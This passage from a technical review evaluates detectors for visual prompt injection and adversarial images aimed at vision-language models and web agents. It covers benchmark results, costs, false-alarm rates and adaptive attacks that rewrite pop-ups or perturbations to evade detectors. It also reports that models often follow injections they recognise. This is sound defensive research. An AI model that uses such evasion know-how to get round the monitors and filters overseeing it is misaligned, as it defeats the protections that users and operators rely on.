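Du and colleagues also tested Embedding-I, with a different version of CLIP. Its recall was 44% and its false positive rate was 25%, compared with 3% and 0.3% in WAInjectBench. The AUCs were much closer, at 65.2% and 60.5%, so most of the gap probably comes from the threshold. Both AUCs are low, which means Embedding-I is poor at ranking attacks above clean images.

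### Training on pairs of web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Perplexity and Purdue University, reports the strongest results for screenshots. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with an attacked page and a copy without the injection. Most of the injections come from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Because the paired pages are otherwise the same, a detector can't succeed by learning which topics or layouts are common in attacks.

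Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train a small guard model with 0.8 billion parameters. Alongside the usual classification loss, they added a term that compares the scores of the two pages:

0.5 × ln(1 + exp(0.5 − s₁ + s₂))

where s₁ is the score of the attacked page and s₂ is the score of its clean copy. If both pages score 2, the term is 0.49. If the attacked page scores 3 and the clean one 1, it falls to 0.10. Training therefore rewards the detector for responding to the injection and not to the rest of the page.

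The detector scores a small version of the whole screenshot and overlapping full-width sections, each 1,536 pixels high. The page gets the highest of these scores, so the harmless parts of a long page don't lower the score from a short injection. An encoder monitor could divide the page in the same way, but it would have to run the encoder several times.

The table gives the results for screenshots in percent. Recall follows from the published accuracy and false positive rate.

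| Detector | F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained guard model | 93.32 | 93 | 6.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompted | 78.70 | 83 | 28.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 64.81 | 64 | 33.83 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, prompted | 37.53 | 25 | 6.72 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, prompted | 34.46 | 23 | 12.47 |

The trained model leads the best prompted one by 14.6 points, but all four prompted models are relatively small or cheap. GPT-6 Astra would probably narrow the gap on screenshots, since it reached an F1 of about 91% on text versions of the same pages, compared with 80% to 83% for Flash-Lite. The trained model also learned from thousands of examples from the benchmark, while the prompted models were given only a general policy.

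The selection of attacks may make the benchmark easier. Chen and colleagues had three language models judge each candidate page twice and kept a page only if at least four of the six judgments were that it contained an injection. The benchmark is therefore likely to lack attacks that language models overlook. Every injection also had to appear in the text versions of the page, which excludes attacks like WebInject that work through faint pixel changes. The best evidence for encoder monitors such as SAEgis is on those attacks, so a guard model of this kind doesn't replace them.

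### Running costs

Encoder monitors are usually much faster than filters. The timings below come from different hardware, so only the first three rows are directly comparable. Those three timings are for one image at a time and include running the encoder, but not loading the data or the model.

| Method | Time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDetect, k-NN | about 6 ms | A100 GPU |
| Response profile, one view | about 13 ms | A100 GPU |
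| Response profile, four views | 29–30 ms | A100 GPU |
| A4D | 9.1 ms | RTX 3090 GPU, 64 images at a time |
| Embedding-I | 40 ms | GPU |
| BrowseSafe++ screenshot detector | 181 ms | GPU |
| SnapGuard | 1.8 s | CPU |
| JailGuard | 6.1 s | GPU |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 14.5 s | OpenAI's servers |
| MirrorCheck | 15 s | RTX A6000 GPU |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed GeoDetect at 6 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the encoder, which the VLM may run anyway. With one view, the response profile adds about 7 milliseconds of calculations outside the encoder. Each of its three altered copies adds about 5.5 more, because it needs another pass through the encoder.

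Response profiles are still fast compared with most filters. At these speeds, one GPU would need 1.7 hours to check a million images with GeoDetect and about 8 hours with the four-view profile. MirrorCheck would need nearly six months on the hardware it was tested on.

Fares and colleagues report that using fewer image-generation steps cuts MirrorCheck's time from 15 seconds to 1.2, but the lower figure seems to leave out the comparison of the two images. In their breakdown of the 15 seconds, captioning takes 0.2 seconds, generation 5 and the comparison 10. Cutting generation from 50 steps to 10 would save about 4 seconds, and captioning plus the faster generation comes to exactly 1.2 seconds.

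Price can matter as much as speed. Chen and colleagues report that checking text versions of web pages with their trained detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 with frontier models.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a service receives a million images and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with 96% recall and a 2% false positive rate would do well on most of the benchmarks above. Here it would catch 96 attacks but also flag 19,998 of the 999,900 clean images, so only about one in 209 flagged images would be an attack.

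For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one clean image in 10,000. None of the test sets in WAInjectBench or *SnapGuard* is large enough to measure a rate that low. GPT-4o flagged two of 722 clean screenshots, or 0.3%, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be between 0.08% and 1%, which would mean 800 to 10,000 false alarms in this example.

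False alarms also accumulate over a task. If the detector wrongly flags 6.08% of clean pages and its errors are independent, an agent that visits 20 clean pages has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9392²⁰). Checking the parts of a page separately has a similar effect. WAInjectBench's combined text detector flags 2.48% of clean text segments, but pages average 6.7 segments, so Liu and colleagues estimate that it would flag 15.5% of clean pages.

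### What should happen after an alarm?

Blocking is the simplest response, and how much it disrupts ordinary tasks depends almost entirely on false alarms. Chen and colleagues put their text detector in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced each flagged page with a notice. The detector blocked 94.5% of pages with the original injections, though attackers who rewrote their injections got through much more often. It also blocked 6.9% of clean pages. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%, so nearly every wrongly blocked page seems to have caused a task to fail. Blocking can also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the task.

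A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the example above, the first detector flags 20,094 images. Suppose a slower detector, with 93% recall and a 0.3% false positive rate, then examines only those. If the two detectors make independent errors, 89 attacks and 60 clean images remain flagged, so most of the remaining alarms are real. At 14.5 seconds per image, the second check would take about 81 hours, compared with 168 days for all one million images.

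The second detector has to recognise the attacks that the first one finds. GPT-4o has roughly these error rates on hostile forum posts, but it caught none of the WebInject perturbations. If an encoder monitor flagged 96 such images, GPT-4o would probably classify them all as benign. WAInjectBench shows the same problem with majority voting among its five image detectors. Voting eliminated false alarms but cut average recall to 1.2%, because the detectors tended to catch different attacks. Counting an image as an attack if any detector flagged it gave 50% recall and a 14% false positive rate.

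A developer can also restrict what an agent may do after an alarm. For example, an agent comparing prices could still read a flagged page, but it would need the user's approval to buy anything, send a message or submit a form. A false alarm would then briefly interrupt the user instead of ending the task. The restriction should stay in place after the agent leaves the page, since the attacker's text may still be in its context.

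Software outside the model should enforce the restriction, because a model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the separate detection test.

Restricting actions does little when the harm is in the answer. One of the VWA-Adv attacks makes the captioning model give a product's price as $2.00 instead of $23.50. The agent can then give the user the wrong price without clicking anything. A jailbroken chatbot needs no tools to write harmful instructions. In these cases, the developer has to check the image again, clean it or inspect the answer before the user sees it.

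## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the detection rates so far come from standard attacks that ignore the detector. A real attacker might know about the detector and change the attack to evade it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks have badly weakened most of the detectors tested against them, although the reports of several tests leave out information that readers need to interpret the results.

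### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

A defence can score well by exploiting a peculiarity of a standard attack. One example is *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), a defence for CLIP that makes five altered copies of each image by flipping or rotating it. If the copies' embeddings all differ from the original's in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and uses that direction to correct the embedding. Across 13 datasets, CLIP with ATAC classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly, but only 60.2% of clean ones.

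Su and Balogh attribute the unexpected rise in accuracy under attack to the standard attack pushing the embedding directly away from the correct label, so that reversing the push leads back to it. They then tested variants of the attack that used no knowledge of ATAC. On six datasets, accuracy was 81.4% against the standard attack, 54.1% against a version that stopped as soon as CLIP chose a wrong label, and 35.4% against one that aimed for a particular wrong label. An attacker with a slightly different goal would have undone more than half of the protection.

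Many earlier defences failed once someone designed an attack for them. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks had already defeated earlier methods that protect image classifiers during use. The same has happened with text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and that Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight they tried.

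### What an adaptive test has to report

A successful adaptive attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the detector is robust, because someone else may design a better attack. Either result is hard to interpret unless the paper reports what the attacker knew, how large the attack's budget was, and how many of the images still fooled the model.

An attacker may know only the VLM, may also know how the detector works, or may even have the detector's weights and thresholds.

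The budget for a perturbation is usually the largest allowed change to a pixel. For a written attack, it may be the number of attempts. A larger budget can make a defence much less effective, even when the attacker doesn't know the defence exists. With Xing and colleagues' defence, raising the pixel limit from 1/255 to 4/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on attacked images from 39.2% to 20.6%, although the team had strengthened the defence for the second test. As *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) points out, the attacker doesn't have to stay within the budget that a defence was configured for.

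The last requirement rules out attacks that get past the detector but do nothing, such as submitting an unchanged image. In the invented example below, each attacker submits 100 images.

| Attack | Images that fool the model | Flagged among those | Fool the model and get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Adaptive, version A | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Adaptive, version B | 10 | 2 | 8 |

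Among the images that fool the model, the detector's recall is 25% for version A and 20% for version B. Version A still gets more than seven times as many working attacks past the detector, so recall alone would wrongly suggest that B is slightly more dangerous.

### GeoDetect

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the model, the geometric score and the rule for setting the threshold, but measured distances to a different set of clean images than the detector did. The table gives AUC in percent for attacks on the image encoder, first without and then with knowledge of the detector.

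| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional CLIP | 99.99 → 67.82 | 99.97 → 74.47 | 98.45 → 83.81 | 99.54 → 93.14 |
| Transformer CLIP | 100 → 61.16 | 100 → 68.44 | 99.37 → 31.56 | 99.98 → 83.82 |
| ALBEF | 99.75 → 51.38 | 98.54 → 71.53 | 94.99 → 71.78 | 91.80 → 89.86 |
| TCL | 96.10 → 51.27 | 98.01 → 74.19 | 90.88 → 77.15 | 89.32 → 88.70 |

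The k-NN score fell from almost perfect to poor on every model, and to barely better than guessing on Flickr30k with ALBEF and TCL. As a rough guide, if the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 61% would catch about 11% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and one with an AUC of 84% would catch about 40%.

LID held up much better on COCO, where it lost less than one point on TCL. But with the transformer CLIP on Flickr30k, its AUC fell to 31.56%, well below chance, so it usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. On COCO, LID kept an AUC of 83.82% with the same model, and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Reversing the rule on Flickr30k wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would then miss the ordinary attacks that it currently separates from clean images almost perfectly.

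Across all the models and attacks in this test, LID's average AUC was 73% on Flickr30k and 90% on COCO, while k-NN's was 56% and 72%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect "remains robust under this challenging setting" and still reliably distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. That is a fair description of LID on COCO, but not of k-NN.

The results for the adaptive attacks include AUCs but not success rates. If most of the adapted images no longer fooled the model, GeoDetect did better than its AUCs suggest, because avoiding detection usually made the attack fail. If most of them still fooled the model, k-NN offers very little protection.

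The adaptive attack also seems weaker than it could have been. An attacker who knows about a detector can ignore that knowledge, so a well-designed adaptive attack should never be easier to catch than an ordinary one. Yet when the attack targeted the fused representation of image and text, LID's AUC rose from 74.26% to 89.83% on Flickr30k with ALBEF and from 83.95% to 94.64% on COCO with TCL. Different detector settings may explain part of the increase. The adaptive tests on these two models used 32 reference images instead of 64, and 20 neighbours for LID instead of 40, so the before-and-after figures for ALBEF and TCL don't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

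The team ran a second type of adaptive attack, which they consider stronger. They say GeoDetect is also robust to this attack, but the main paper gives no figures for it.

### The response profile

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response profile and four geometric scores under the same protocol, with a separate detector-aware attack for each detector. The table gives AUC in percent for PGD, CW and Flow, in that order, followed by the average.

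| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Average | STL-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 82.4, 78.6, 76.9 | 79.3 | 86.0, 81.4, 84.1 | 83.8 |
| k-NN | 73.5, 70.8, 63.2 | 69.2 | 77.6, 74.9, 69.0 | 73.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.1, 69.9, 64.0 | 69.3 | 76.8, 74.1, 68.6 | 73.2 |
| KDE | 72.8, 68.7, 65.1 | 68.9 | 78.4, 76.2, 71.1 | 75.2 |
| LID | 68.4, 66.8, 61.7 | 65.6 | 67.0, 64.8, 62.7 | 64.8 |

The response profile did best against every attack on both datasets, averaging about 9 to 10 points higher than the best geometric score. But its average AUC was 15 to 20 points lower than in the standard test, where it reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on STL-10 with a ViT-B/16 encoder and the same three kinds of attack. The two tests followed different protocols, so the drop doesn't precisely measure what the attacker gained from knowing about the detector.

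Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUC of 79.3% corresponds to a recall of about 31% at a 5% false positive rate, compared with the 92.85% measured in the earlier test with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. A service that relied on the profile at that false positive rate would miss most of these adaptive attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say that the profile keeps substantial discriminative ability under adaptive attack, which is true of how it ranks images.

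The paper doesn't report how much the detector-aware attacker knew, whether the pixel limits were the same as in the standard test, or how many of the images still fooled CLIP. The profile may lead because 43 measurements are harder to disguise than one distance, which would be a real advantage. Or the attack may have been poorly suited to a complicated detector, in which case a better attack would reduce the lead.

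The two papers report conflicting results for LID. It was clearly the more robust of the two scores in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests, but here it was the worst of the five detectors on both datasets. One team tested caption matching and the other classification, and each designed its own attack. Given the conflicting results, neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a detector.

### False stability

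In their main tests, Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know that the defender will add noise and measure the drift. They warn that an adaptive attack might break the defence, and they outline one but report no results for it.

Su and Balogh ran that attack and another of their own on six datasets, with a pixel limit of 4/255. CLIP with the false-stability defence was 16.46% accurate on images from the ordinary attack, but 1.28% and 2.78% accurate on images from the two adaptive attacks. (The published averages don't quite match the results for the individual datasets, which average 1.1% and 2.4%, but the conclusion is the same.) On photos of pets, accuracy fell from 24.64% to zero under one of the adaptive attacks. Because these figures give CLIP's accuracy with the defence switched on, they show directly that the images still fooled the model, which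 an AUC would not. They don't show whether the drift rule failed to flag the images or the correction that follows failed to repair them.

ATAC did better than the false-stability defence, but it also lost most of its protection. Its published average fell from 76.67% to 7.21% under an adaptive attack that triggered its correction, and to 24.25% under one that tried to avoid triggering it. The attacker had full access to the defence, including the alterations it applies and its threshold. A defence can therefore fail even when its detector works, if its response to a detection is open to attack.

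*Beyond False Stability* uses stronger noise and a better threshold, but the attacker in its main tests is also unaware of the defence. The paper defends this assumption as realistic, because attackers often work from public models and don't know what a particular service has added. It also argues that the assumption suits its method, which uses noise only to detect attacks and leaves the image unchanged. The second argument is weak, because an attacker who knew about the defence could still try to keep the drift below the threshold. It is an open question whether the attack would still work. The answer matters because strong-noise drift separates ordinary attacks from clean images so well.

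### Pop-ups that adapt to the defence

Besides changing pixels, an attacker who uses written instructions can change the words or the look of the page. Zhang and colleagues published AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark for this kind of adaptation, in November 2026. It includes Embedding-I, the classifier that takes a CLIP embedding of the screenshot as input.

The benchmark places pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. A pop-up might ask the user to confirm that they are human or to sign in again. It looks harmless, but its button leads to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page that asks for permissions. An attack succeeds only if the agent requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission before the defence raises an alarm.

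The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works but doesn't have its weights. For each page, a language model rewrites the pop-up in response to the defence's output, with at most ten attempts. The links and the user's task stay the same. The test doesn't include pixel-level perturbations.

The agents run on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. One type of agent sees the screenshot and a list of the page's clickable elements, while the other sees only the screenshot. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for each, in that order, over 540 runs per agent and defence. WARD is a guard model that also takes the user's task and the page's code as input, and DeAction checks each action before the agent takes it.

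| Defence | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3, 92.0 | – |
| Embedding-I | 89.3, 92.0 | 95.6, 96.9 |
| LLaVA, prompted | 89.3, 92.0 | 95.9, 95.9 |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 87.0, 91.5 | 92.0, 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9, 24.3 | 80.6, 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4, 60.9 | 74.1, 88.3 |

Embedding-I flagged none of the fixed pop-ups, so the attacker had nothing to evade. The rise to 95.6% and 96.9% must come from more persuasive pop-ups. Some of the increase for the other defences probably has the same cause, but the benchmark doesn't report how well the adapted pop-ups work against the same Qwen3-VL agents without a defence, so we can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of evasion.

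SnapGuard shows the clearest effect of adaptation. It performed by far the best on the fixed pop-ups, but nearly all of its alarms came from its check for unusually smooth pages. An attacker who controls a page can change how smooth it looks. With at most ten attempts per page, the attacks succeeded about four times in five.

WARD cut the attack success rate to zero for both agents on an older set of pop-ups that openly state the malicious instruction. It made almost no difference on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pop-ups, even though they weren't tailored to WARD. Embedding-I didn't reduce the success rate on either set.

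No encoder monitor could solve this benchmark from the screenshot alone, because the button's destination is in the page's code, not in the picture. A real sign-in notice and a malicious copy can look identical. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence of how well a better encoder monitor, such as SAEgis, would detect a perturbation that an attacker has adapted to evade it.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their attack pages, which cut the success rate of the fixed pop-ups to zero for both agents. But when the team replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the retrained detector flagged 76.7% of them for the agent with the element list and 38.9% for the agent without it. The original detector had flagged 1.1% in both cases. The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The team doesn't report new adaptive attacks on it.

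The success rates could underestimate a determined attacker, since only ten attempts were allowed and the model that rewrote the pop-ups was also an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Attacks might succeed less often against a more capable agent, which could recognise a suspicious sign-in page without help. The largest agent in the benchmark has 30 billion parameters.

### Which detectors have faced an adaptive attacker?

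| Detector or defence | Tester | What the attacker knew | Did the test check that the attack still worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDetect: k-NN and LID | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Model, score and threshold rule, but not the detector's reference images | No success rates with the results |
| Response profile, k-NN, Mahalanobis, KDE and LID | Vashagh and Razavi-Far | The detector; no further details | No success rates |
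| False-stability defence | Su and Balogh | How the defence works | Yes, through CLIP's accuracy |
| ATAC | Su and Balogh | The whole defence, including its settings | Yes, through CLIP's accuracy |
| Embedding-I, SnapGuard, WARD and DeAction | Zhang and colleagues | How the defence works and its responses, but not its weights | Yes, through the agent's actions |
| Strong-noise drift rule | Nobody in the main tests | – | – |
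| SAEgis | Nobody in the main experiments | – | – |

The tests in the first two rows come closest to testing a pure encoder monitor, but they are the ones without attack success rates. Where the testers did check that the attack still worked, they were testing whole defences or filters for web agents.

Monitors that read the language model's hidden states may also be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite text-only work by Rahman and Alouani, who used endings that worked on many different prompts to evade detectors that read a language model's activations. Monitors such as NEARSIDE and HiddenDetect may have the same weakness, but that work didn't test them.

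### Do secrecy and extra layers help?

A developer might argue, with some justification, that real attackers know less than these tests assume, or that several defences together would make an attack too difficult. Many attackers will use a ready-made attack on a public model and never find out which detector caught them. The standard detection rates are the relevant ones for those attackers.

Existing tests provide little support for relying on secrecy. GeoDetect's attacker didn't have the detector's reference images, yet k-NN's AUC fell to between 51% and 74% for attacks on the image encoder. The paper doesn't test an attacker who had those images, so we can't tell how much withholding them helped. AdaptiveVPI's attacker had no access to any defence's weights, only a description of how the defence works and feedback on earlier attempts. A service that visibly blocks flagged images gives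 similar feedback with every upload. Several of these detectors also have public code, so an attacker could practise on a private copy without alerting anyone.

Hiding which model the agent uses doesn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues took the adapted pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL and showed them, unchanged, to two other models behind the same defences. The attacks succeeded on average 84.1% and 92.2% of the time on Gemma 4, and 94.7% and 83.9% of the time on Muse Glimmer. An attacker could therefore develop a pop-up on one model and use it against another.

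The evidence for combining signals is a little better. The response profile, which combines many measurements, kept a higher AUC than any single distance. ATAC, which uses five altered copies, kept more accuracy than the false-stability defence. Attacking it also took longer, about 0.65 seconds per image compared with 0.12 to 0.15. Su and Balogh count this as an advantage, but an attacker could still prepare 1,000 images in 11 minutes, and the delay would only matter to an attacker with little to gain.

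Adding a detector to a hardened encoder can also help, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Xing and colleagues applied their defence to three versions of CLIP that they had trained on attacked images using other researchers' methods. Average accuracy at a limit of 1/255 rose from 20.0% to 33.9% on one version and by 2 to 3 points on the other two. The team had to measure the drift with the original encoder because the hardened ones barely react to small pixel changes. One defence can therefore interfere with another, so a developer can't assume that their benefits add up.

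The usual calculation for combined detectors also assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose an adaptive attack gets past each of three detectors 60% of the time. With independent errors, only 21.6% of attacks (0.6³) would get past all three. But an attacker who knows about all three can look for an image that evades them together, so the true rate could be higher. Combining detectors also adds false alarms, even without an attack. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of clean images, the three together could flag nearly 6%.

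A combination of detectors could, in principle, still be much harder to beat, because a single small perturbation would have to fool the model, evade an encoder monitor and survive an input filter. None of these tests includes such an attack. A useful experiment would attack the detectors one at a time and then together, under the same limit on pixel changes, and count the images that both fool the model and get past the detectors.
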